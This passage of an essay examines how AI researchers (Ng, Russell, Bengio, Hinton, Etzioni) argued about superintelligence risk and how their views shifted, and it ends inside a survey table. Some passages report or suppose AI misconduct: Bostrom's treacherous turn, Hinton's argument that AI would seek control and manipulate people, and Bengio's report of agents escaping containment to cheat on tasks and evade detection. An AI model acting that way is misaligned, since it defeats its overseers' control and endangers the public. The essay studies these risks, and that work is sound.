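Other people changed the remark more than Ng had. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology in October 2017, Etzioni (2017) said Ng had told people that preventing AI from turning evil "is like disrupting the space program to prevent overpopulation on Mars". Etzioni added that this ignored the technical difficulties and the potential benefits. Ng had called early work unproductive and thought the fears led people to waste resources, but he had not compared safety research to sabotaging AI. The altered version turns a pointless activity into a destructive one. It also suggests that the people warning about AI wanted to hold it back, although the 2015 open letter, which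 Etzioni had signed, asked only for more research.

The term "killer robots" also led to confusion between hostile AI and autonomous weapons. When 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations in 2017 to ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) cited Ng as a less concerned observer. It quoted his Mars comparison with a new ending, "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". But Ng had been answering questions about machines turning on humanity, not about weapons that armies might soon buy. A drone that picks its own targets needs neither sentience nor human-level AI, and no one could reasonably claim that such drones were centuries away.

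### What the comparison assumes

Ng's argument has four premises, although he did not state all of them every time:

1. Dangerous AI is hundreds of years away.
2. Nobody can do useful work on the problem yet.
3. People will see the danger coming in time to deal with it.
4. Starting early takes attention and money away from more important problems.

Ng's evidence was about the limits of current methods. Knowing that the danger was centuries away would have justified delaying even a fifty-year safety programme, but his evidence did not establish that. He explained the limits best to Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*. Almost all the economic value of AI at the time came from supervised learning, in which a program studies many inputs paired with the correct outputs, such as sound clips and their transcripts, and learns to predict the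 output for new inputs. Ng called this "such a narrow form of learning". Humans also learn by observing the world without labels, and computers had only rudimentary ways of doing that.

This was a good reason to doubt that speech recognisers would grow into superintelligent machines, but it does not support an estimate such as three hundred years. That would require knowing how fast new ideas will come, and Ng repeatedly said that he did not know. In the spring 2015 interview he even said that he could not tell what would happen in five years. In a profile by Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he again suggested that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away, a range so wide that it mostly shows he did not know. Muehlhauser had drawn a more careful conclusion in his article for the World Economic Forum. He wrote that because progress depends on breakthroughs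 in algorithms that are hard to predict, people should distrust confident claims that such AI is very far away as well as those that it is near.

Ng's own account of recent progress also made new ideas look less necessary. He told Harris that much of the improvement in machine learning came from more computing power and more data, which he compared to a rocket's engine and fuel. He admitted that this opinion was unpopular among academics. If he was right, a method that learned far less efficiently than a human might still achieve a lot with enough computing power.

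If nobody can do useful work on the danger yet, that would be enough to support Ng's conclusion, even if the danger were only twenty years away. The premise is plausible, because Ng thought that a dangerous machine would depend on some technology "that we haven't heard of yet", and it is hard to design safeguards for a technology that nobody has imagined.

Some people who took the risk seriously agreed with part of this. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"), one commenter who had looked into the issue still thought Ng's remark about productive work seemed accurate, at least in the ordinary sense of "productive". The commenter objected to the comparison with Mars, because work on overpopulation there would clearly be worthless, whereas slow and uncertain work on AI safety might still be worth doing.

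A speaker in a discussion published by the Future of Life Institute disagreed with the premise more directly. The speaker had noticed that researchers who did not want to think about superintelligence quickly brought up control, transparency and bias when they described their own projects, and these problems in existing systems would also matter in more advanced ones. The speaker also pointed out that overpopulation is already an issue on Earth. People could therefore begin on part of the problem without knowing what a superintelligent machine would look like. That possibility weakens the claim that there was nothing to do, though a later section considers how much such work achieved.

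The comparison also depends on the assumption that there would be ample warning. Before Mars could become overcrowded, people would have to land there, build a base and then build a city. They would know the population throughout and have decades left to act at every stage. Bostrom's intelligence explosion would leave far less time, and his treacherous turn would hide the danger until it was too late. Bostrom may be wrong about both, but Ng needed to argue that dangerous AI will arrive slowly and visibly, and he did not do so in these interviews.

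Ng wrote on Quora that fears of evil AI were already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he gave no example. A few researchers and a committee cost very little, and he did not object to committees. His point about jobs was more serious. He expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, and he told Higginbotham that governments might have to provide a basic income or pay people to study. At Stanford he accused others of using the hype about evil AI to "whitewash" job losses, and said that Silicon Valley should own up to them. This is a good reason to discuss jobs, but a government can prepare for unemployment and also fund research on AI safety, and Ng offered no evidence that one had crowded out the other.

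### Russell's plan to move to Mars

Russell answered Ng in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from *Human Compatible*. He began by arguing that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. An emergency project would begin at once, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

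Russell then attacked the comparison itself. He argued that it sounds convincing partly because people find it very unlikely that anyone would try to move billions of humans to Mars. But companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI ever more capable, with very little thought about what would happen if they succeeded. He said a better analogy would be a plan to move everyone to Mars "with no consideration for what we might breathe, drink, or eat" there.

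Russell's version corrects a fault in the original. Overpopulation would be a distant side effect of settling Mars, but a lack of air would kill the first people to arrive. If control is like air, researchers need to solve it before they build the machine. His version also fits companies that were openly trying to build general intelligence, such as DeepMind, better than it fits Baidu's work on speech and advertising. Fusion's reporter had set Ng's views beside those of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

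But Russell also assumes that early work could be useful, which Ng had denied. People planning a trip to Mars know what lungs need and can test an air supply on Earth. Astronomers can calculate the asteroid's path, and engineers understand roughly what it would take to push it aside. In 2015, however, nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work, so nobody could be sure that a safety method developed then would apply to it. Russell shows that a danger being far off is a poor excuse for waiting, but he does not show in this passage that early work would succeed. Elsewhere in the article, he does argue for a definite research goal, which is to replace machines that pursue a fixed objective.

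Ng's original remark, in which he explained how he spent his own time as an engineer, is much easier to defend than the one-line version when that is read as a verdict on whether anyone should worry. A field does not need every capable person to work on its most distant problem, and he was right that the software he was building would not turn evil. He also kept reminding people about jobs when many reporters wanted to talk about robots. All of this is compatible with asking a few other people to study the long-term risk, and in March 2016 he more or less accepted that.

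### What Ng has said since

In September 2015 Ng guessed that fear of superintelligence was just past its peak, although he told Harris he might be wrong. The fear grew instead. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a former student of Ng's, joined many AI researchers in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ng responded by publicly asking for people who could explain the risk to him. He said he respected many of the signatories but did not see how AI could cause human extinction.

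The conversations did not persuade Ng. In October 2023 he called the talk of extinction vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). In *AI is a General Purpose Technology*, a written statement he gave the US Senate late that year, he said he had spoken with many of the leading voices on catastrophic risk. He wrote "I just don't get it" and said he saw no plausible path to extinction. He thought most of the arguments came down to "it could happen", and said he could no more disprove them than prove that radio signals from Earth will not bring aliens to wipe people out.

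He no longer relied on centuries of delay. Instead he estimated the risk over the next hundred years by splitting one scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, for example as a way to cut carbon emissions: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
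- The rogue system gains the ability to kill every human: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng calculated that, at that rate, this disaster would happen about once every billion years. He called the calculation an illustration with debatable assumptions, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

The method is sensible because it shows critics where to disagree, but the result depends almost entirely on the three guesses. Someone who put the steps at 5%, 50% and 20% would get 1 in 200, which is 50,000 times higher. The steps may also be connected. If the leading systems come from similar data and training, whatever made one go wrong may have affected the others, and they would then offer poor protection against it. The second figure therefore has to be the chance that they fail once a rogue system already exists, which could be much higher than their usual chance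 of failing. Ng also counted only the death of every human, which leaves out existential catastrophes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

He justified the low first figure by saying that advanced systems are "already smart enough to know" that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. This answers the paperclip example better than anything he said in 2015, because it addresses how a machine interprets an instruction. But a system can know what people want without having that as its goal, and Bostrom's treacherous turn scenario assumes such a system.

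Ng still expected a warning. He argued that well-funded drug companies would probably be using AI to produce many new cures cheaply before terrorists with few resources could use it to design dangerous organisms, and governments could watch for that. The comparison with Mars includes no such warning sign, but the sign helps only if governments can act after the cures appear and before the weapons do.

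Ng also asked the Senate to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set out realistic AI disasters step by step and estimate how likely each one is. Eight years earlier, he had not known how to work on the problem productively. He made this request even though he now thought extinction even less plausible than he had then.

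## Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later changed their minds

In 2023, when Ng was asking people to explain how AI could cause extinction, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both at least as eminent as Ng, had just decided that it might. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had spent several years telling interviewers that he was not worried about superintelligence. In 2015 he thought the danger was unrealistic given how people built AI. Hinton, Bengio's mentor, who worked at Google, already doubted in 2015 that people could control a machine cleverer than themselves, but he did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

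### Bengio's interviews, 2015 to 2018

In the March 2015 issue of Popular Science, Bengio talked mainly about how frightening stories could harm his field and even endanger researchers. According to an unattributed subheading in Sofge's online Popular Science article, researchers "would be baffled" if they could soon build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse. The remark is probably Bengio's. University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) reports that in 2012 he called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm and added, "But ask me again in 10 years."

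The comparison was a reasonable description of AI at the time, but it works as a forecast only if machines match simple animals before they do anything more worrying. Chatbots later wrote passable essays, though they could not find their way around a kitchen as a mouse can.

Bengio explained himself more fully in January 2016, in an interview for MIT Technology Review. Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", as Musk had put it. Bengio replied that nobody had suddenly found "some magical recipe". Journalists liked stories about a breakthrough in someone's garage, he said, and companies liked to announce that AI was almost here, but the real work consisted of many years of small steps. He then made several claims that people could later check:

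- **Self-improvement is slow and narrow.** A machine learns from millions of examples, so it improves "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". The algorithms do not program themselves.
- **Learning without labels is unsolved.** People had to label huge numbers of images to show a self-driving car which parts were pedestrians and which were road. Humans and animals do not learn like this, so "we're missing something big".
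- **Machines do not understand language.** Bengio would say that a machine understood a paragraph when it could answer any question about it reasonably, as a human would. He thought this was still far off.
- **Deep learning is not enough.** Researchers would have to combine it with older work on reasoning and logic, and he thought they should pay more attention to neuroscience.

This was more useful than Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years", because Bengio named abilities that should make readers reconsider if AI gains them. But he gave no dates, and nearly everything he said was about the methods of 2016. When Knight asked whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control, Bengio answered that this is "not how AI is built these days", which leaves open how people might build it later.

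According to the magazine's less careful subtitle, people who worry about dangerously intelligent machines "are misunderstanding the state of computer science". Bengio had given this some support by saying that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far. But when Knight suggested that it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio replied, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." In the foreseeable future, he worried more about lost jobs and about misuse, such as bad military applications and manipulative advertising. He wanted society to agree on a response rather than leave the matter to "the law of the jungle". He disagreed with those warning about intelligent machines over which danger came first, but he did not think they were wrong to raise the subject.

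In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum discussion of the interview, one commenter thought Bengio had thoroughly addressed the idea of imminent danger but not the possibility of extinction later on. A doctoral student from Bengio's laboratory wrote that he had spoken with him about the risk several times and that Bengio's views had already shifted.

In 2018 Bengio told the writer Martin Ford "I'm not concerned" about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, according to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but he called the scenarios "not realistic" given the science of the time and what he could foresee.

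### Hinton at the Royal Society

Hinton's best-known remarks from this period come from a conversation with Bostrom. Both men had spoken at a Royal Society meeting in London. Raffi Khatchadourian, who was writing his November 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, found them talking as it ended. Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070," and then said, "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

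Hinton seems to have taken the phrase from Bostrom. Earlier that day, an audience member had objected that people would not be able to contain AI. Bostrom answered with some frustration that one camp thought the problem was probably hopeless and the other thought it would solve itself, so neither saw a need to make an effort now.

When Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton replied, "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." He believed that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet"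 they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can, because biology has wired mothers to respond, but that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

Hinton's position was closer to fatalism than to dismissal. He expected governments to misuse AI and suggested nothing that anyone could do about it. Quoting only the date would make him sound like Ng, but he did not offer it as a reason to relax, and he was at least as pessimistic as Bostrom about control. He carried on with his research because he wanted to find out how intelligence works, and he admitted that this did not justify it.

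### Bengio's account of his change of mind

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The following month he wrote that there had been an "unexpected acceleration" and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago", as quoted in Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*.

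Bengio gave a much fuller explanation later that year in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He began by correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had never said this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing something useful for humanity. The headline made him sound more desperate than he was. A subtitle in 2016 had also misrepresented him, by making him sound too dismissive.

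For most of his career, which began in 1986, Bengio had treated intelligence as a purely scientific puzzle. He thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away", and his other reasons for not worrying depended on that timeline. He expected society to enjoy large benefits from AI long before any danger arose. Like Ng, he argued that it was hard to design safety mechanisms for the eventual machines because they would probably work very differently from existing ones. And the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that "it was difficult to feel a threat".

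Bengio's own forecast was a poor reason to be this calm, since the safety work might take decades too. He seems to have planned for the longest timelines in his range and paid little attention to the shortest.

Bengio had also read the case against his view in a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which he evaluated before the book came out in 2019. That September he debated the subject online with Russell and LeCun. The draft made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman machines, and he says he understood the argument intellectually. But he had not taken in what it meant for his own career, and he still believed AI research was on a good course, given some adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought existential risk deserved attention but would matter only in the distant future.

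When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found cases where it wrote nonsense, which suggested that it was still far from the slow, deliberate reasoning he calls system 2. Within a month or two he was more impressed. The best systems had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected, and ChatGPT could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better.

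Bengio was especially struck by how little new science this seemed to have required. He thought the developers had probably kept the same basic design principles and mainly used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. He and others had argued in their papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that deep learning still lacked. If scale alone had produced part of this reasoning ability, fewer new ideas were missing than he had supposed, and he had been working for more than two years on a training method that might produce the rest. He now expected human-level AI in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

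That range runs from 2028 to 2043, with only a 10% chance that the date falls outside it. That is a lot of confidence for someone whose last forecast had just failed. A reader could accept his evidence that the date had moved closer and still prefer a much wider range.

Bengio also came to think that superhuman AI would follow human-level AI almost automatically, for a reason he credits to Hinton. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, whereas computers can exchange information many orders of magnitude faster, so many copies of one system can study different material at the same time and share what each has learned. This does not require a machine to redesign itself, so it avoids some of the doubts about Bostrom's intelligence explosion.

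The new systems also seemed to weaken sceptics' frequent reassurance that machines would have no goals of their own unless someone gave them some. Within months of ChatGPT's release, programmers had built AutoGPT, a program that cheaply turned a chatbot into an agent pursuing goals on the internet. Bengio began to read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

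### Hinton's reasons in 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that few people had believed machines could become smarter than humans. Like most of his colleagues, he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but he no longer did. His remark to Bostrom about 2070 fits that earlier estimate.

Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that Hinton at first considered the companies' language systems powerful but "inferior" to humans. In 2022, as the companies trained larger systems on much more data, he came to think that they were overtaking the brain in some ways. He also extrapolated from recent progress, and DW quotes his advice to compare AI with its state five years earlier and "propagate" the difference forwards. This is weak evidence by itself, since AI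 had stalled before after periods of fast progress. His point about copies of a model sharing what they learn is a better reason to expect machines to pull ahead.

At the EmTech Digital conference that month, in remarks reproduced by AI Impacts, Hinton explained how such machines might become dangerous. Sooner or later, he said, someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, or intermediate steps toward a larger goal. A system would quickly find that gaining control was "a very good subgoal", because control would help it reach its other goals. It would not need a body, because a machine much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them. Someone who can manipulate people, he said, can "invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself".

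This is Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, almost unchanged since 2014. Hinton had decided that machines capable of killing people might arrive fairly soon, but he had not discovered a new way for them to do it. He still worried about misuse, and warned about bad actors and about fake images and text that would leave people unable to tell what was true.

He later described himself to The New Yorker as "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". That accurately describes his public warnings but seems to understate his earlier private concern, given what he had told a reporter for the magazine in 2015.

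### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were listed first among the signatories. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* notes that leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems also signed.

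Both men had also signed the much milder open letter of January 2015. The 2023 statement is only about extinction, so signing it is much better evidence that someone took the possibility seriously. It is still weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, and someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as comfortably as someone who put it at 50%. LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the 2023 statement.

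### Their views in 2025 and 2026

Bengio turned his own research to AI safety. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, with $30 million from donors including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to The Next Web, it is trying to build what he calls "Scientist AI", which would understand the world and make predictions about it but could not act on its own. A system with no goals would not develop instrumental ones. The difficulty is commercial as much as technical, since companies were competing to sell agents that do act. By September 2026 LawZero also had CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

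In October 2025 Bengio expected major risks within five to ten years, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports his view that the worst outcomes were so bad that even a 1% chance was "not acceptable". In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, he said that companies' AI agents had already escaped containment to cheat on tasks they had been set, tried to avoid detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks. These events are far from human extinction, but they are close to what the argument about instrumental goals predicts, since the agents broke out in order to do well at an assigned task. In 2016 Bengio had not described anything of the kind as realistic.

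Hinton usually puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. He still makes the argument about subgoals that he made in 2023. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026, the month he briefed US senators, Hinton said a system might derive subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people", even without a malicious user.

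Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that the 10–20% figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

Huang was right that nobody can measure this probability the way an insurer measures the risk of bus crashes. There are no past cases to count, as Bengio had conceded in 2023. But very low estimates, including Ng's 1 in 10 million, have the same problem, so Huang's objection is no reason to think the risk is small. The bus comparison is also weak because a passenger can usually wait for the next bus and lose little, whereas giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up new medicines and much else.

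Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that Hinton thinks AI development will not stop and that AI is too valuable in science, medicine and education to give up. He wants developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must, and he thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare. On 13 October, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

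Hinton has become less fatalistic. In 2015 he classed himself with those who saw no point in trying to prevent AI from exterminating humanity. Galchen (2024) recounts in *Are We Doomed?* that in January 2024 he was still telling students that he had timed his life perfectly and was "going to die before the end". By November 2026 he saw "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, but he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people could still do a lot to prevent it and were not trying nearly hard enough.

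### What a change of mind proves

Bengio's forecast changed because chatbots in 2022 did things he had not expected for decades. But nobody had known how to control a superhuman agent in 2019 either, and Russell's book had explained the problem. Bengio understood it then but set it aside, and he weighed it about four years later, once the danger seemed close. One reason he gives for the delay is that the danger had seemed distant. He also suggests a less flattering reason, that researchers find it painful to think their work may be destructive and so look for reassuring arguments.

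The expected date mattered more for Hinton. In 2015 he already believed that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, so he had a reason to speak up once he expected machines more intelligent than people within 5 to 20 years instead of after 2070. His idea that digital minds have a built-in advantage over brains gave him another reason.

Bengio and Hinton's change of mind doesn't show that the danger is real. The evidence that persuaded them was public, and LeCun saw the same chatbots without changing his mind. If Popular Science was wrong to treat quotes from four researchers as settling the question in 2015, quotes from these two can't settle it now. They had also just made a bad forecast, which is a reason to be careful with their next one, although their mistake was to expect slower progress than occurred.

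Bengio's and Hinton's opinions are also not fully independent. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", but they were reacting to the same few products, and Bengio soon adopted Hinton's argument about hardware. According to *Experts are highly concerned*, Hinton has said that he thinks the risk is above 50% but lowers his published estimate to 10–20% because others disagree. Counting his estimate alongside those other experts' views therefore partly counts their views twice.

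Bengio's and Hinton's reversals refute the idea that only people who do not understand AI worry about it. Bengio's account also shows that he had not studied the danger closely when he called it unrealistic in 2018, and that he held this opinion partly because the alternative was unpleasant. Other researchers may have thought harder about it. But reporters who asked Bengio about it in those years got an expert's view of current AI and a much less expert view of its long-term risks.

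Bengio has argued that the disagreement itself is a reason for precaution. "If we disagree it means we don't know," he told the Financial Times in May 2023, and people who do not know whether something is dangerous must protect themselves. His essay illustrates this with a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about a possible nuclear chain reaction. Fermi gave it a 10% chance and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. In his interviews of 2015 and 2016, Bengio was cautious in Fermi's way, about what he claimed rather than about what might happen to the world.

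The principle is sensible for modest precautions, such as the research that the 2015 letter asked for. It cannot justify every precaution, because experts disagree about many things and Ng could use the same argument to demand protection from hostile aliens. The treaties and controls that Bengio wanted by 2026 would be far more burdensome than a research programme, so they need stronger support than expert disagreement. He now tries to provide it by citing what AI agents have done.

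## Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey and the reply by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell

In 2015 Popular Science quoted four unworried researchers, and Scott Alexander listed ten who took superintelligence seriously. Neither count showed how common either opinion was. To find out, Etzioni asked a large group of senior researchers one question in March 2016. Their answers are good evidence that eminent people in AI expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, if it came at all. But the headline of his article about the results was about whether superintelligence was a threat, which he had not asked. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed this out six weeks later in the magazine that had published the article.

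### The essay of December 2014

Etzioni had already answered Musk and Hawking in an essay in December 2014, about a week after Hawking's BBC interview. He argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy. In the extracts printed in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared an AI that starts "doing what it wants for its own purposes" to a calculator that starts making its own calculations. He traced the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant. He also wrote that programs could not yet read elementary school textbooks or pass fourth-grade science tests. Unjustified fear, he warned, might lead people to constrain AI and lose advances that would save lives.

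The school tests are relevant only to how soon clever machines might arrive, and the lost benefits only to the drawbacks of caution. The claim that such machines would be safe therefore depends on the example of the calculator, which is convenient because a calculator does nothing between key presses. The dispute is over whether a machine that can solve almost any problem would be equally passive.

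Readers raised this at once. In *[link] Etzioni* (SeekingEternity, 2014), a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that a system can be dangerous without any purposes of its own. A powerful problem-solver told to make the trains run on time might find that the surest method was to get rid of people. The commenter also thought a programmer could easily turn a tool into an agent by running it in a loop. Another commenter, who partly defended Etzioni, also suspected that general intelligence and autonomy go together, but thought that nobody had shown this rigorously and that stories about paperclips were no substitute for a proof.

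The defence was reasonable in 2014. In 2023, AutoGPT did more or less what the first commenter had described by running a chatbot repeatedly until it had worked through a task.

### One question to 193 Fellows

Early in 2016, Bostrom spoke at the annual AAAI conference in Phoenix. Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls some researchers complaining on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. On a panel after Bostrom's talk, Etzioni drew supportive laughs by pointing out that it had contained no data, though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea.

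In early March, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows. The survey included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, with the words "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills", and the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied within about a week. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

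| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni's survey was better evidence of expert opinion than any collection of quotations. He had not picked the respondents for their views, the group was clearly defined, and its members had usually contributed to AI for at least ten years. The response rate of 41% was decent for such a survey, but 113 Fellows did not answer, and nobody knows whether they agreed with those who did. The 74 who answered "more than 25 years" or "never" were 92.5% of the respondents but only 38% of the Fellows Etzioni had asked.

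The question's format left out more information than the missing responses did. Each respondent had to choose one period, with no way to express doubt. Suppose a Fellow thought there was a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, a 60% chance that it would come later and a 20% chance that it never would. That Fellow would naturally choose "more than 25 years". If all 54 Fellows who chose this answer had thought the same, the results would be identical, yet most respondents would have seen a one-in-five chance of superintelligence by 2041. Anyone deciding when to begin safety research needs to know about such a chance, but the survey had no way to measure it.

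Etzioni's article also contained a reason to be careful with experts' dates. It mentioned that machines had surpassed people at Go and referred readers to an earlier story in the magazine titled "Google's AI Masters Go a Decade Earlier than Expected". Conitzer similarly noted that most AI researchers had dismissed the techniques behind that success before a few persistent people made them work, so experts' predictions can be far off "even in the very short term". He thought that predicting as far as the end of the century was humanly impossible. This uncertainty applies to early dates as well as late ones, but it makes a confident "not for 25 years" harder to rely on.

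### From "more than 25 years" to "not a threat"

Getting from the Fellows' answers to the headline takes four steps, of which Etzioni stated only the first two:

1. Of the respondents, 92.5% think that superintelligence is more than 25 years away or will never come.
2. Anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
3. Something beyond the foreseeable horizon is not a threat to humanity.
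4. Therefore, the experts do not think that superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

The phrase "foreseeable horizon" in the second step is Etzioni's own. He had not asked the Fellows how far ahead anyone could see, but wrote that the 92.5% figure meant "in essence" that superintelligence was beyond that horizon. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* soon dropped that qualification and reported that 92% of the experts "thought that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon", as if they had said so themselves.

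In an interview with Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, Etzioni also predicted that in 25 years driving would be a hobby and that people might not be allowed to drive on busy city routes. This is compatible with his position on superintelligence, because it is easier to predict the spread of an existing technology than the invention of a new one. But if researchers cannot foresee whether something will be invented in the next 25 years, they also cannot rule it out.

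Etzioni did not accept the third step, and nobody should. Near the end of the article he wrote that there were many valid concerns about AI, from jobs and autonomous weapons "even to the potential risk of superintelligence". He told Carmichael that hostile AI was reasonable to think about on a time frame of 50 or 100 years and more, which is roughly Bostrom's time frame. He concluded in the text that the data did not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon. That is a fair answer to the claim in a Newsweek headline he quoted, that AI was coming and "could wipe us out", but not to Bostrom's book, which does not predict superintelligence on that horizon.

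Etzioni printed comments from three Fellows, none of whom gave a reason to think that superintelligence would be safe. One expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never", and another wrote that AI was competing with millions of years of evolution of the human brain. The third called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI. Of the 80 respondents, 44 identified themselves, and Etzioni named four, including Brooks and Hinton. A year earlier, Hinton had told Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" about controlling AI.

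Magazine editors usually write the headlines, so Etzioni may not have chosen this one. By November 2019 the magazine had changed it to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), though the article's web address still contained the old wording. The new headline is milder but has the same fault, because the Fellows had said nothing about how much of a threat AI was. In July 2026, the list of selected works on Etzioni's University of Washington page still gave the original title.

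### The survey that Etzioni attacked

Etzioni wanted to replace the figures in *Superintelligence*, which came from a survey Bostrom had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. He complained that Bostrom relied on data collected in Greece and gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions. The full account of the survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave both, and it had come out three months earlier, on 18 June 2016.

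*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups: people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Most participants at the Oxford conferences did technical work and wanted the field to return to building general AI. Etzioni's article mentions the Thessaloniki conference and the Greek association but not the most-cited authors, the group most similar to the Fellows he surveyed.

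Müller and Bostrom described a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is close to what this report calls human-level AI. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, assuming no major disruption to science. A respondent who expected it late could therefore still record a small chance of it coming early. Müller and Bostrom also asked how the machine would affect humanity in the long run, and each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

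| Group | Replies | Year for 10% chance | Year for 50% chance | Year for 90% chance | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
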